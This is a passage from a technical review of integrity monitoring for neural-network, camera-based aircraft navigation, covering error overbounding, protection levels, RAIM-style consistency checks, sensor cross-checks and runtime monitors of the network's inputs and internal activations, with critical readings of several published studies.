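Exchangeability is also a strong assumption. Successive images from one approach are not exchangeable with an image from another approach, nor are images from Florida with images from a Swiss valley. The guarantee covers only the average miss rate, so if one image in ten is hazy, an overall miss rate of 1 per cent could mean 10 per cent in haze and none elsewhere.

Bruvik and colleagues cite Yang and Pavone (2023), who computed conformal bounds for keypoints and converted them into a set of possible poses. Such a set is not yet a protection level, because it doesn't separate the possible faults or divide the integrity risk among them.

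Engineers working on satellite navigation usually rely on overbounding. They replace the real errors with a simple distribution, often a wider Gaussian, whose tails are at least as heavy. With s for the widening factor, every multiple x of the stated standard deviation must satisfy

P(|error| > xσ) ≤ 2Φ(−x/s),

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. Suppose the largest of 10,000 errors is 6 stated standard deviations. A bell curve that gives such an error a chance of one in 10,000 needs s = 6/3.89 = 1.54, and the bound for 10⁻⁷ moves from 5.33 to 8.2 stated standard deviations. An engineer who has widened σ by only 20 per cent would miss most of this increase.

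Overbounds are useful because the overbounds of the corner errors combine into an overbound for the position error, provided the corner errors are independent, symmetric and most frequent near zero. But the data in this example only reach probabilities of one in 10,000, and from there to one in ten million the engineer assumes that the real tail falls at least as fast as a bell curve. For satellite navigation, physical models and years of monitoring support such an assumption. For the Student-t errors described above, a bound of 8.2 standard deviations would be far too small.

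Zhu and colleagues explain why a single error distribution should not be used for all corners. In one of their chessboard images, the errors differ between corners in shadow, in bright light and near an overexposed patch. Repeating the detection hardly changes these errors, so they are biases rather than noise. If a runway network always places each edge half a pixel too far inward, the runway looks 1 pixel too narrow. At a height of 60 m, the computed height is then about 0.8 m too large in every image, and averaging does not remove the error. The engineer has to bound such biases and add their effect to the protection level as a separate term.

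A heavier-tailed overbound doesn't help if it misdescribes the actual errors. Zhu and colleagues review a lane-tracking system from 2019 that used a Student-t overbound. At times, its combined satellite and camera position was less accurate than the satellite position alone, probably because the assumed camera errors did not match the real ones.

### An early attempt on city streets

Gupta and Gao believed they were the first to compute protection levels from a learned error model. Their system is for a car with one camera and a three-dimensional laser map of the streets. It starts from an estimated position, uses the map to draw what the camera should see from there, and gives the drawing and the real image to a network. The network outputs the error in the estimated position and the error's covariance.

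The network may be wrong about both, so the system runs it again from 24 randomly chosen positions nearby. The offsets between these positions are known, so the 24 estimates should agree once the software subtracts the offsets. If they disagree, the network is unreliable at this place or the street looks repetitive. The software combines the estimates into a mixture of 24 Gaussians, giving less weight to those far from the median, and calculates the protection level from the tails of the mixture.

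Gupta and Gao used the KITTI dataset, which a research car recorded around Karlsruhe in Germany. They trained on 11,455 images from six drives and tested on 4,441 images from another. The integrity risk was 0.01:

| | Sideways | Along the road | Vertical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error exceeded the bound, network covariance alone | 5% | 5% | 2% |
| Error exceeded the bound, full method | 1% | 1% | under 1% |
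| Average margin between bound and error | 0.49 m | 0.77 m | 0.38 m |
| Alert limit | 0.85 m | 1.50 m | 1.47 m |
| False-alarm rate | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.14 |

On the new drive, the learned covariance alone failed up to five times as often as it should. The 24 extra runs corrected this at the 1 per cent level, and in many of the remaining failures the protection level was above the alert limit, so the system would have raised an alert anyway. But the extra runs also brought the false-alarm rate in the sideways direction to about one half, which is too high for any driver or autopilot to use.

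When Gupta and Gao asked for an integrity risk below 0.01, either the failure rate did not fall to match, or the bounds and false alarms grew sharply. They suspect that their uncertainty model does not describe errors with a probability below 0.01. An integrity risk of 0.01 is 50,000 times the Category I limit of 2×10⁻⁷ for aircraft.

Giving outlying answers less weight tightened the bounds in this test without raising the failure rate. However, Zhu and colleagues warn that if 60 per cent of the measurements share a bias, rejecting the minority throws away the good ones.

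Five years later, Bruvik and colleagues instead listed the possible faults explicitly and used the geometry of known points to limit the effect of each, so their bound doesn't depend on a network's estimate of its own rare errors. They have tested the method only in simulation, whereas Gupta and Gao used real images.

### What engineers can do about the tail

An engineer can avoid measuring the network's errors down to a probability of 10⁻⁷ by dividing them at, say, five times the stated standard deviation. The engineer then treats smaller errors as noise, which an overbound covers, and larger ones as faults, which the misfit check has to catch.

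The assumed fault rate can then be quite pessimistic. Suppose that in the simulated runway case each corner is faulty with probability 10⁻³ instead of 10⁻⁴. Recomputing the bound raises λ from about 7 to 8, which increases the fault term by 15 per cent and the noise term by 4 per cent. Those increases are acceptable, but at a fault probability of about 1.3×10⁻³ the method fails. Two corners would then be wrong together once in 100,000 cases, and because a double fault cannot be detected with only four corners, this uses up the whole integrity risk of 10⁻⁵. With the Category I figure of 2×10⁻⁷, the highest fault rate the method can handle is about 1.8×10⁻⁴.

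Testing can confirm such rates. Showing that a corner is faulty less than once in 1,000 cases takes about 3,000 independent cases without a fault, and showing a rate below 1.8×10⁻⁴ takes about 16,000. The cases must come from airports outside the training data, and the rate must hold in the worst permitted condition, because a fault rate averaged over clear days does not bound the rate in haze. As with the filter's noise setting, a minimum value for σ limits the effect of a single overconfident output.

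The system can also discard the most uncertain keypoints if it has enough of them. Klushyn and colleagues removed about one keypoint in six, which eliminated many cases where the network had confused a left leg with a right leg. If the only keypoints are the four corners of a runway, discarding one leaves six coordinates to solve for the six unknowns of the pose, with none left over to check the result. With 20 keypoints, the system can discard several and still check the result.

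None of this covers a taxiway that resembles the runway, which could cause the network to misplace all four runway corners together on every approach to one airport. The engineer has to give such failures their own share of the integrity risk, and the evidence against them has to come from outside the image.

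## Checking the network against geometry and other sensors

A protection level covers an undetected fault only if a separate check rejects the larger faults. For runway corners, that check is an adaptation of RAIM, the consistency test that satellite receivers run on their own measurements. It requires more measurements than unknowns, and it works without the true position or any insight into the network. But a network that puts every corner on the wrong runway can pass this check, so the engineer also has to compare the camera's measurements with those from other sensors.

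### How RAIM checks satellite ranges

A satellite receiver solves for four unknowns, so any four ranges fit some position exactly, even if one is wrong. A fifth range makes a fault detectable, because the five rarely agree on one position when one is wrong. A sixth lets the receiver find the faulty satellite by leaving out each satellite in turn and looking for the five ranges that agree.

Residual-based RAIM makes this a statistical test. Close to the true position, the ranges change almost in proportion to the position, so

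z = Hx + v + f.

Here z is the list of measurements, each divided by its standard deviation, and x is the list of unknowns. H contains the slopes that relate z to x, v is random noise, and f is the fault, which is zero when every satellite is healthy. The receiver finds the best-fitting x, subtracts the measurements this x would produce from the real ones to get the residuals, and sums their squares.

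Without a fault, this sum follows a chi-squared distribution with n − m degrees of freedom, where n is the number of measurements and m the number of unknowns. This is the distribution of the sum of the squares of n − m independent draws from a standard bell curve. Its average is n − m, so a much larger sum indicates a fault or noise larger than stated.

As with runway corners, the residuals after the fit show only part of the fault. If one range is 60 m too long, the satellites' geometry determines how much of the 60 m shifts the position and how much appears in the residuals.

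### The same check on runway corners

Valentin and colleagues adapted this test to runway images in their 2025 paper. The software fits a pose to the corners the network detected, then uses that pose to project the surveyed corners back into the image. It divides each difference between projected and detected coordinates by the network's predicted standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up. A 3-pixel difference adds 9 to the sum if the predicted standard deviation is 1 pixel, but only 1 if it is 3 pixels.

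Four corners provide two redundant measurements, so the sum has two degrees of freedom. In this case the chi-squared formula is simple:

P(sum > s) = exp(−s/2).

A threshold of −2 ln(10⁻⁵) = 23.0 on the sum gives a false alarm on one fault-free image in 100,000. The sum averages 2 for fault-free images.

A false-alarm probability of one in 100,000 per check is too high for the Category I continuity requirement. If errors stay correlated for about three seconds, as in Daedalean's recordings, a 150-second approach contains about 50 independent checks, and false alarms would affect one approach in 2,000. The requirement allows about one in 12,500. Meeting it would take a threshold of 26.7, even if false alarms were the only cause of interrupted approaches.

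The false-alarm rate also depends heavily on the stated uncertainties. If the true errors are 20 per cent wider than stated, every sum is on average 1.44 times as large, and the rate at a threshold of 23.0 rises to

exp(−23.0/(2 × 1.44)) = 3.4×10⁻⁴.

That is 34 times the intended rate, or one approach in about 60. The effect is stronger with more keypoints. Twenty keypoints leave 34 degrees of freedom, and the same understatement then raises the rate from 10⁻⁵ to almost one in 100, which would interrupt more than a third of all approaches. An engineer who adds keypoints to improve the position therefore also needs better-calibrated uncertainties.

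The algorithm printed in the 2025 paper would reject good images and accept bad ones. It computes the chi-squared density at the observed sum and rejects the image if that density is high, but with two degrees of freedom the density is highest for a perfect fit. The surrounding text gives the correct rule, which is to reject an image when the sum exceeds the threshold.

The paper also claims that slight underconfidence, meaning stated uncertainties that are too large, keeps the monitor sensitive but causes more false alarms, though its preceding analysis implies the opposite. If the stated uncertainties are 20 per cent too large, the false-alarm rate falls to about 6×10⁻⁸, and a fault has to be 20 per cent larger to trigger an alarm. Underconfidence is still the safer mistake because the protection level also grows by 20 per cent, so it still covers the larger undetected faults.

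An alarm does not show which of the four corners is wrong, because any three fit some pose almost perfectly. A fifth keypoint or an attitude from the inertial unit adds enough redundancy to identify the wrong corner. Bruvik and colleagues leave this step, and its effect on the protection level, to future work.

### Testing the check with a misplaced runway end

Valentin and colleagues tried the check on their 1,261 validation images. With the corners the network predicted, the sums closely followed the chi-squared curve. They then recomputed every sum as if the network had misplaced the runway by 184 m, the size of the error in their example of a misidentified far end. The new sums were clearly separate from the normal ones.

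The team tested the check with an artificial fault, applying the same displacement to every image, instead of collecting the network's real mistakes. The paper gives no rate of missed detection. Even if the check missed none of the 1,261 cases, that would only support a miss rate below about one in 420 for this type of fault, while the Category I example with an assumed corner fault rate of 10⁻⁴ requires one in 4,000.

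The result also depends on the viewing distance. If the 2,000-pixel camera is 3 km from a 3 km runway, placing the far end 184 m too close moves each far corner by about 1.7 pixels. With a stated standard deviation of 1 pixel, this adds at most 5.6 to the sum, which otherwise averages 2, and the check would miss the fault about 99 times in 100. An assessor should therefore ask for detection rates at each distance and for short and long runways.

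A misplaced runway end also makes two corners wrong. A four-corner system may still detect this, as the test showed, but when the attitude is unknown, its protection level covers only one wrong corner. When the inertial unit supplies the attitude, two correct corners are enough to determine the position, and the protection level can cover errors in the other two.

The close match with the chi-squared curve is slightly surprising, because the same network's errors were about 20 per cent wider than stated, which should have raised the average sum from 2 to about 2.9. The corner errors may have been correlated. The fitted pose absorbs much of any error that the corners share, which lowers the sum. If so, two departures from the assumptions cancelled out, and a good match does not prove that the stated uncertainties are correct.

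### Results from real drone flights

*Visual Measurement Integrity Monitoring for UAV Localization* (Li and Waslander, 2019) applies the RAIM idea to a small drone flying through a machine hall. ORB-SLAM2, an open-source program, estimated the drone's position by matching points in images from a pair of cameras to a stored map. It finds the points using hand-written rules, so the experiment tests the monitor but not a neural network.

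Satellite faults are rare enough that two seldom occur together, but more than a tenth of the points in an image may be wrong. The software therefore removes the points that contribute most to the sum of squares, refits the pose, and repeats until the sum is below the threshold. If too few points are left, it declares the position unsafe. Otherwise, it computes a protection level, assuming that at most one wrong point remains.

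Li and Waslander compared this protection level with the usual bound of three standard deviations, which should contain 99.7 per cent of errors if the noise model is correct. A laser tracker measured the drone's true path. With the program's default noise setting of 1 pixel, the three-sigma bound held in only 22 to 54 per cent of images in one horizontal direction, depending on the flight. The protection level held in about 85 per cent on one difficult flight and about 95 per cent on the other four. With settings of 1.5 or 2 pixels, the protection level held in about 95 per cent on the difficult flight and almost 100 per cent on the others.

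This is a large improvement over ignoring faults, but a bound that fails in one image in 20 falls far short of aviation requirements. Li and Waslander's fault term may explain part of the shortfall. They assume that an undetected fault is no larger than the detection threshold, but noise can cause a larger one to be missed. Bruvik and colleagues add a margin for this noise, so with four corners they allow for a fault of about 7 noise units, compared with 4.8 at the threshold.

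On the difficult flight, Li and Waslander suspected errors in the stored map. The position error was 3.2 cm against the laser tracker, but 1.1 cm when they used a map the program had built and compared the result with the program's own path, which removes the effect of map errors. If the map was at fault, many points were wrong in a consistent way, and a monitor that relies on the same map cannot be expected to detect this.

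### Errors that leave no misfit

In the RAIM equation, any fault of the form f = Hd has the same effect on the measurements as moving the vehicle by d. The fit therefore leaves only noise in the residuals, and the estimated pose is wrong by d. With enough keypoints, such a fault requires coordinated errors in many of them, but many image errors have a single cause that affects all the points.

One example is a sideways shift of all four corners, which the solver fits as a change of heading. If the shift is 10 pixels and the camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels, the heading is wrong by 10/2,000 of a radian, or 0.29 degrees. For corners within 100 pixels of the image centre, the remaining misfit is less than 0.03 pixels, so the sum of squared misfits stays at its normal value.

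If the inertial unit supplies the attitude, the solver cannot change the heading to fit shifted corners and has to move the estimated position sideways. At 2 km from a runway 3 km long, the best fit is a 12 m move, which shifts the near corners by 12 pixels but the far ones by only 5. This mismatch raises the squared sum by about 62, well above the threshold of 30.9 for five degrees of freedom. If the corners are all shifted by 7 pixels, the sum rises by only about 30, so the check may miss the error and leave the position 8.5 m off to the side. Supplying the attitude makes a large shift detectable, but an undetected smaller one causes a position error instead of a heading error.

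If the network precisely marks the corners of a parallel runway of the same size instead of the intended one, the corners fit an aircraft position displaced by the distance between the runways. This leaves no misfit to detect, even with more keypoints or with the attitude supplied. Mistaking a narrower taxiway for the runway is easier to detect, because the taxiway's width implies a greater distance than the rest of its outline does.

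Mixing up the corners can have a similar effect. Four detected corners can be matched to four surveyed ones in 24 ways. A flat rectangular runway looks the same after half a turn, so if the network confuses near-left with far-right and near-right with far-left, the corners perfectly fit an aircraft at the opposite end. Bruvik and colleagues exclude this position by restricting their solver to positive heights and to distances on the approach side. For map-based navigation in general, Zhu and colleagues recommend treating a wrong match as a separate kind of fault with its own probability.

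Zhu and colleagues describe several other causes. Motion blur can create a second copy of every corner, displaced by a similar amount, and if the software picks the wrong set, a check on the residuals may miss the error. Strong overexposure moves the edges of bright areas and can shift neighbouring corners in similar ways. Both problems are easier to detect in the image itself, with a blur detector or a limit on overall brightness.

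The solver can also fail when the corners are correct. In a simulation by Zhu and colleagues with five noise-free points, a poor first guess led the solver to a wrong pose. They warn that the misfit at such a wrong pose can be almost as small as at the true one. Starting the solver from several different poses reduces this risk.

Timing errors are just as hard to detect from the corners. If the system gives an image a timestamp a tenth of a second later than when it was taken, an aircraft flying at 70 m/s is 7 m ahead of its computed position, but the corners still fit perfectly. The engineer has to measure such delays on the ground and include the remaining error in the protection level.

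### Comparing solutions with and without the camera

Solution separation compares the position computed from all the sensors with positions that each leave out a suspect sensor. If leaving out a sensor moves the position further than noise alone would, that sensor is probably faulty.

Suppose a system averages three independent height measurements, each with a standard deviation of 2 m. The camera gives 114 m, the satellite receiver 100 m and the altimeter 101 m, so the average is 105 m.

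| Sensor left out | Average of the other two | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 100.5 m | 4.5 m |
| Satellite receiver | 107.5 m | 2.5 m |
| Altimeter | 107 m | 2 m |

When all three sensors are fault-free, each change has a standard deviation of 0.82 m, and a threshold of 3.8 m produces about one false alarm in 100,000 checks. Only the change for the camera exceeds this threshold.

The same comparison gives a protection level. If the camera is faulty but the check passes, the average of all three sensors is within 3.8 m of the average of the other two, which contains only ordinary noise. Suppose the camera is faulty on one approach in 1,000 and camera faults may contribute an integrity risk of 10⁻⁷. The error in the two-sensor average may then exceed its bound in one case in 10,000, so the bound is 5.5 m. The protection level for a camera fault is 3.8 + 5.5 = 9.3 m, just below a 10 m alert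 limit.

This bound holds whether the network misplaced one corner, chose the wrong runway or reported far too small an uncertainty, so it covers the consistent errors that the corner check misses. However, the other sensors must come close to meeting the requirement without the camera, and they must not be faulty at the same time as the network.

*GNSS-Imaging Data Fusion for Integrity Enhancement in Autonomous Vehicles* (Baldoni, Battisti and colleagues, 2022) applies solution separation to road vehicles. A camera measures how far the vehicle is from the centre of its lane, and combining this distance with a digital map constrains the position computed from satellite signals. The study simulated 24 hours of satellite movement as seen from 39 places around the world, for an integrity risk of 10⁻⁷.

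As expected, the camera greatly reduced the sideways protection level. It also reduced the protection level along the road, by about 70 per cent when the receiver used only GPS and by about 15 per cent when it also used the European Galileo satellites. The camera doesn't measure distance along the road, but satellite errors in different directions are correlated. If the receiver's errors tend to lie along a diagonal, learning the sideways error also reveals much of the error along the road.

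These results assume that only satellites can fail. Baldoni and colleagues take the lane markings in the image as given and assume a calibrated camera, good light, good weather and well-kept markings. The camera measures the position within a lane but does not identify the lane. If the system picks the wrong lane from the map, the sideways position is wrong by a lane's width, typically about 3.5 m, which is far larger than the 0.1 m standard deviation assumed for the camera measurement.

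If an opaque network finds the markings, the engineer has to add a camera fault to the list of faults. With the fault and false-alarm rates that Baldoni and colleagues assume for satellites, the sideways protection level would then be at least seven standard deviations of the satellite-only position, however precise the camera is, and most of the sideways gain would disappear.

Zhu and colleagues found the same omission in earlier work. One urban system used a fisheye camera to check which satellites were in direct view, but did not account for errors in the camera's output. Another system, for aircraft landing, converted the camera's view of a landmark into artificial satellite ranges so that ordinary RAIM could include them, but accounted for camera errors only as errors in those ranges.

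### What each sensor can check

The engineer has to know which errors each sensor can reveal, and which inputs it shares with the camera position.

| Check | Errors it can detect | Errors it misses | Possible shared causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner misfit | Some corners out of line with the rest | All corners wrong together; a similar runway | Image, calibration, runway database |
| Inertial prediction | Sudden jumps | Errors present from the start; slow drift | Earlier camera corrections, supplied attitude |
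| Satellite position | Wrong runway, large constant errors | Errors of a few metres | Runway selection, position of the image crop |
| Radio altimeter | Wrong height, wrong runway width in the database | Sideways errors | Position used to look up the terrain |
| Barometric altimeter | Large height errors | Sideways errors; small height errors | Published runway height |
| Map limits | Impossible positions, such as below ground | Plausible wrong positions | Map errors |

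An inertial unit is good at detecting jumps. If the network switches from the runway to a taxiway 180 m away, the camera position jumps sideways between two images although the inertial unit measures no such movement. If the network mistook the taxiway for the runway from the first image, there is no jump to detect. A slow drift can also go undetected. An error that grows by 0.2 m per second is hard to distinguish from a small error in the inertial velocity, and a filter that keeps correcting the inertial position with camera measurements will follow the drift.

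The engineer can prevent this by keeping a second inertial solution that the camera never corrects. This solution is useful only for a short time, because an accelerometer error of 0.01 m/s² causes a position error of 4.5 m after 30 seconds and 18 m after a minute.

A satellite position is accurate enough to reveal a wrong runway, but it may be too imprecise to check height. Suppose the aircraft follows the camera height, which has a standard deviation of 1 m, and the satellite height has a standard deviation of 2 m. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of 2.2 m, so a false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁵ requires a threshold of about 10 m. A camera fault must be at least 18 m for the check to miss no more than one in 10,000. An error of that size is well within the 40 m horizontal alert limit but exceeds the 10 m vertical limit.

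A radio altimeter, which times the echo of a radio signal from the ground below, can close this gap. If its error has a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the same calculation gives a detectable camera error of about 9 m. The altimeter would also have revealed the database error that made the runway a tenth too large, because it doesn't use runway dimensions. But at the decision height the aircraft is more than a kilometre from the runway, so the system needs an accurate terrain profile and must not use the camera position to look up the terrain. A barometric altimeter needs no terrain profile, but a pressure setting that is wrong by one hectopascal shifts its height reading by about 8 m.

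Comparing two positions doesn't show which is wrong. If the camera-derived and satellite-derived positions differ by 180 m, the network may have picked the wrong runway, or a spoofer may have shifted the satellite-derived position. The coordinates in the runway database may also be wrong, in which case the aircraft can be correctly lined up with the runway despite the disagreement. A third source, such as the uncorrected inertial solution, can often show which position is wrong.

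Hidden connections can make two sensors agree when they should not. For example, if the satellite position is used to select the part of the image given to the network, a spoofed position could direct the network to the wrong runway, and the camera result would then agree with the false position. Choosing the runway from the flight plan and searching the whole image removes this connection. The engineer has to trace every input to each check, because even a small share of faults missed by both monitors can use up the allowed risk.

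The satellite comparison is also unavailable when the camera takes over because of jamming. If the camera and satellites agreed until shortly before the outage, the inertial unit can track the aircraft's movement from the last agreed position for perhaps half a minute. An aircraft that lost its satellites half an hour earlier has no recent agreed position to start from. Its altimeter can check the height and the corner misfit can reveal an inconsistent outline, but neither can detect that the camera has mistaken a parallel runway of the same size for the right one. At airports with parallel runways, the camera should therefore not take over after a long outage unless another aid, such as a ground radio beacon, can confirm that the aircraft is approaching the right runway.

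## Recognising inputs the network cannot handle

The misfit check and the comparisons with other sensors test the network's answer. Engineers can also monitor the image before the network processes it and the network's internal values during processing. These monitors matter most when the camera is the only sensor guiding the aircraft, because few other sensors are then available to reveal a wrong position.

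An image can pass one of these tests and fail another, so it helps to keep three questions apart:

| Question | What the monitor examines | A problem it can catch | A problem it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the aircraft inside the operational design domain? | Position, attitude, speed, weather, time of day | An approach from too far to one side | A permitted condition that the training images lacked |
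| Does the image resemble the training data? | Image statistics, disagreement between networks | Dense fog, a noisy camera | A familiar-looking image that the network gets wrong |
| Has the network found the features it needs? | Numbers inside the network | A crop of empty fields | The wrong runway, complete with markings |

### Checking the operating conditions

The simplest monitor compares sensor readings with the written limits. In the Daedalean design that Balduzzi and colleagues describe, the monitor takes a rough position from satellite and inertial sensors and checks that the aircraft is where the system is allowed to work. Comparing this position with the runway database also shows whether any runway could be in view. This second check could have rejected the river that the prototype briefly tracked in Florida, if no real runway was nearby.

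Because programmers write the rules, an assessor can review this monitor like any other conventional software. However, the monitor needs a position from the sensors that the camera is supposed to check or replace. A spoofed position can make the monitor switch the network off when it is working well, or leave it on outside its limits.

*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a flight test of such a monitor. A six-rotor drone stood in for an air taxi, and a neural network searched its camera images for people on the landing site. The drone could fly at up to 100 m, but the network's domain covered only heights of 20 to 50 m, speeds of up to 10 m/s and camera angles within 10 degrees of normal. An air taxi with these limits would be outside the network's domain for the last 20 m of every landing,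 so it would have to finish looking for people before then.

Torens and colleagues made twelve flights and recorded 6,993 images, some deliberately taken outside the limits. They flew at 10 m and 80 m, tilted the camera by 45 degrees, and covered the lens with adhesive tape to blur the picture. They conclude that monitoring the domain can support both performance and safety, though they set the limits partly by engineering judgement.

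### Comparing the image with the training data

An image can be unusual even though the aircraft is inside every limit. The drone's software therefore also computed four properties of each image: brightness, colour saturation, the share of pixels that lie on edges, and entropy, which measures how varied the grey levels are. With p(i) for the share of pixels that have grey level i, the entropy is

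H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i).

A uniformly grey image has an entropy of 0, and an image that uses all 256 grey levels equally has an entropy of 8. Haze lowers the entropy by narrowing the range of grey levels.

The engineers compute each property for all the training images, fit a curve to the results, and set cut-offs where training images become rare. Separate cut-offs can miss an unusual combination of ordinary values, so Torens and colleagues also use the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how the properties vary together:

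d² = (x − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(x − μ),

where x lists the properties of the new image, μ their averages in the training data and S their covariance. Suppose brightness and saturation have a correlation of 0.9 in the training images. An image that is 1.5 standard deviations above average in both has a distance of 1.5. If it is 1.5 above average in brightness but 1.5 below in saturation, the distance is 6.7, although neither value is remarkable by itself.

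These properties describe the picture as a whole and say little about the runway. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* applied all three kinds of monitor to a network that draws a box around the runway. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways absent from training. The team counted an image as wrong if a predicted box overlapped the true one too little, or if the network missed the runway altogether, which is a less dangerous failure. The last column of the table follows from the published figures:

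| Monitor | Wrong images rejected (share of all images) | Sound images rejected (share of all images) | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Internal activations | 4.0% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

With all three monitors, the system discarded about 41 per cent of the images, but the network was wrong on the rest almost as often as before. The image-property monitor rejected 19.1 per cent of all images, including 4.1 per cent that the network had got wrong. Rejecting the same number at random would have removed 3.9 per cent that it had got wrong. The gains from the separate monitors add up to roughly the gain from using them together, but this is weak evidence that they catch different errors, because random rejection would produce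 a similar result.

The operating-conditions monitor did only slightly better than chance in this test, but it is still worth having. The engineer's error statistics are valid only inside the domain, and the monitor keeps the aircraft from relying on them outside it, whether or not the network works there.

The image-property monitor was far more useful on damaged images. In the strongest simulated fog, the network was wrong on 29.3 per cent of images, and the monitor missed errors on only 1.2 per cent of all images. But it did so by rejecting nearly everything, including correct answers on 66.6 per cent of the images. With a medium blur like that of frosted glass, the network was wrong on 38.6 per cent of images, and the monitor caught less than a sixth of these errors. This was probably because the blur scrambled fine detail without changing the four properties much, and a smeared lens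 could have a similar effect.

### Ensembles and predicted images

Daedalean's second detector used four networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Its score combined each network's uncertainty estimate with the disagreement between the networks' outputs. The team tested it on one kind of unfamiliar input, image crops that an earlier network had wrongly passed on as runways during flight.

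At the chosen threshold, the detector accepted 96.4 per cent of the valid images, and 98.6 per cent of the images it accepted were valid. With a looser threshold, it accepted 99.1 per cent of the valid images, but 12.4 per cent of the images it accepted contained no runway. (The study's text defines the errors the other way round, but only this reading fits how the figures change with the threshold.) The share of accepted images that were valid also depends on how many false runways the team put into the test set, so it would be different in flight.

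The valid images that the detector rejected showed runways that were very far away, very close or hard to see. The monitor therefore shortened the range over which the system could work. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that the score may flag an image merely because it is noisy, even if the training data contained many like it. Using only the disagreement between the networks would avoid this, but the networks can all give the same wrong answer.

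A newer method compares each camera image with a prediction of it. In *GPU-Accelerated Astrodynamics World Models for Spacecraft Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2026), a network learned to predict the images of an approach to a space station. Its training images never showed another spacecraft docked there, so when one was present, the real image differed most from the prediction at that spot. A threshold on this difference classified 44 of 45 approaches correctly (98 per cent). Only 20 of the approaches contained the extra spacecraft, and even a perfect score on 20 cases would be consistent with a miss rate of up to 14 per cent. The difference also grew only as the extra spacecraft filled more of the image, so an alarm may come late.

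These detectors respond to anything new, including harmless changes. In a landing system, a new hangar beside the runway could trigger the same alarm as a truck on it.

### An ordinary image with a confident wrong answer

The network can also be wrong about familiar images. Suppose an aircraft approaches an airport with two parallel runways on a clear morning, and the network marks the corners of the wrong runway. The aircraft is inside its limits, the brightness and contrast are typical, and the image contains markings, edges and a horizon, so the answers to all three questions are reassuring. The network's uncertainty estimate is also small, because the corners are sharp.

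Daedalean's network gave overconfident answers on runways absent from its training data, which is a less extreme case. This could have happened even if the images looked ordinary, because an image can resemble the training images in brightness, contrast or edges without the network having learned the geometry of that runway and its surroundings.

Monitors of internal activations are meant to help here because they examine how the network processed the image rather than the image itself. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* used a simple version that records the values in a late layer for every correct detection in the training data, sorts them into groups and draws a box around each group. If correct detections in one group had a first value between 2 and 5 and a second between −1 and 1, the monitor accepts the pair (4, 0.5) and rejects (4, 3).

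This was the best of the three monitors on clean images. The network had got 38 per cent of the images it rejected wrong, about twice the rate for random rejection. It did poorly on damaged images. With the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6 per cent of images, and this monitor caught about one error in 17, while the image-property monitor caught them all. The noise had apparently disturbed the numbers this monitor relied on. The team therefore recommends filtering out damaged images first.

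### The 2026 Stanford study

Checking whether activations fall inside a box can show that something is unusual but not what it is. Valentin and colleagues aimed in their 2026 study to give the activations a meaning that an assessor can inspect. EASA asks in its guidance for monitoring of a network's input, output and internal representation of the situation, and the team considered monitoring of the internal representation to be the missing part.

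The study used the corner-finding network, a vision transformer, which divides an image into cells and repeatedly exchanges information between them. The network's small output stage works from 384 numbers per cell, and a single number usually has no clear meaning. The theory behind the study is that a feature such as a painted threshold corresponds to a direction, a fixed pattern across all 384 numbers that the network adds to them when the feature is present.

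The team searched for 512 such directions, d₁ to d₅₁₂, so that every cell's list of numbers z is approximately

z ≈ x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + x₅₁₂d₅₁₂,

with no more than eight of the coefficients x different from zero. The algorithm starts with a set of directions, finds the best coefficients, adjusts the directions to reduce the remaining error, and repeats. Valentin and colleagues ran it on about 237,000 lists of numbers from the LARDv2 test images, choosing mainly the cells that mattered most to the output. The result reproduced over 90 per cent of the variation in a batch they had held back.

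The team measured how often each direction was active in each of LARDv2's four image sources, which differ in visual style. They then divided the standard deviation of the four rates by their average. A direction active in 4, 5, 4 and 5 per cent of cells scores 0.11. One active in 12 per cent of cells from a flight simulator and about 1 per cent or less in the other three sources scores 1.4. The team called the lower-scoring half of the directions "content" and the other half "style". In the examples they displayed, content directions responded to threshold markings, tarmac edges and the horizon, while style directions responded to surface textures and drawing artefacts.

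They then estimated how much the output stage relied on each direction by multiplying the direction's weight by its average activity. Content directions accounted for 82 per cent of the total, averaged over five training runs.

For the monitor, the software averages the cells' numbers, giving most weight to the cells that determined the corner positions, and breaks this average down into at most eight active directions. The probability that the image is usable is

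p = 1/(1 + exp(−(b + Σ βⱼaⱼ))),

where aⱼ is 1 if direction j is active and 0 if not. The team forced b to be zero or negative and every β to be zero or positive, so the monitor rejects an image by default and each active direction can only count in its favour. Suppose b is −3 and the weights are 2 for threshold markings, 1.5 for a tarmac edge and 1 for the horizon. The horizon alone gives a probability of 0.12, and all three give 0.82.

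Training also penalised large weights, which reduced most weights to zero. At one setting, the monitor used 34 of the 512 directions, 78 per cent of which were content directions, and reached an AUROC of 0.96 on images held back from its training.

### What the 82 per cent means

Because the median split labels half the directions as content by definition, a network that had learned almost nothing useful would still have 256 content directions. An assessor therefore has to look at the reliance figure, part of which may come from how the team calculated it.

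Suppose two directions have equal weights and equal strength when active, but one is active in 4 per cent of cells in all four sources and the other in 4 per cent of cells in only one source. If the sources are equally large, the first direction's average activity is four times as high, and so is its reliance score. With half the directions of each kind, content would receive 80 per cent of the total even if the output stage had no preference for it. Real directions are less clear-cut, so the effect is probably smaller. But the study includes no comparison with an output stage whose weights are random, so readers cannot tell how much of the 82 per cent reflects what the network learned.

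The study itself contains another reason for doubt. Valentin and colleagues trained two versions of the network, one starting from a model already trained on a huge collection of general images and the other from random weights:

| Starting point | Median test error | Mean test error | Reliance on content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.9 pixels | 4.4 pixels | 82% ± 5 |
| Random weights | 3.2 pixels | 7.4 pixels | 80% ± 4 |

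The worse network's errors were about 70 per cent larger, but it relied on content to practically the same degree. The team acknowledges that the score cannot explain the difference. Both networks would have passed a rule requiring at least 75 per cent reliance on content, and the abstract's description of the share as "almost all" overstates it for both.

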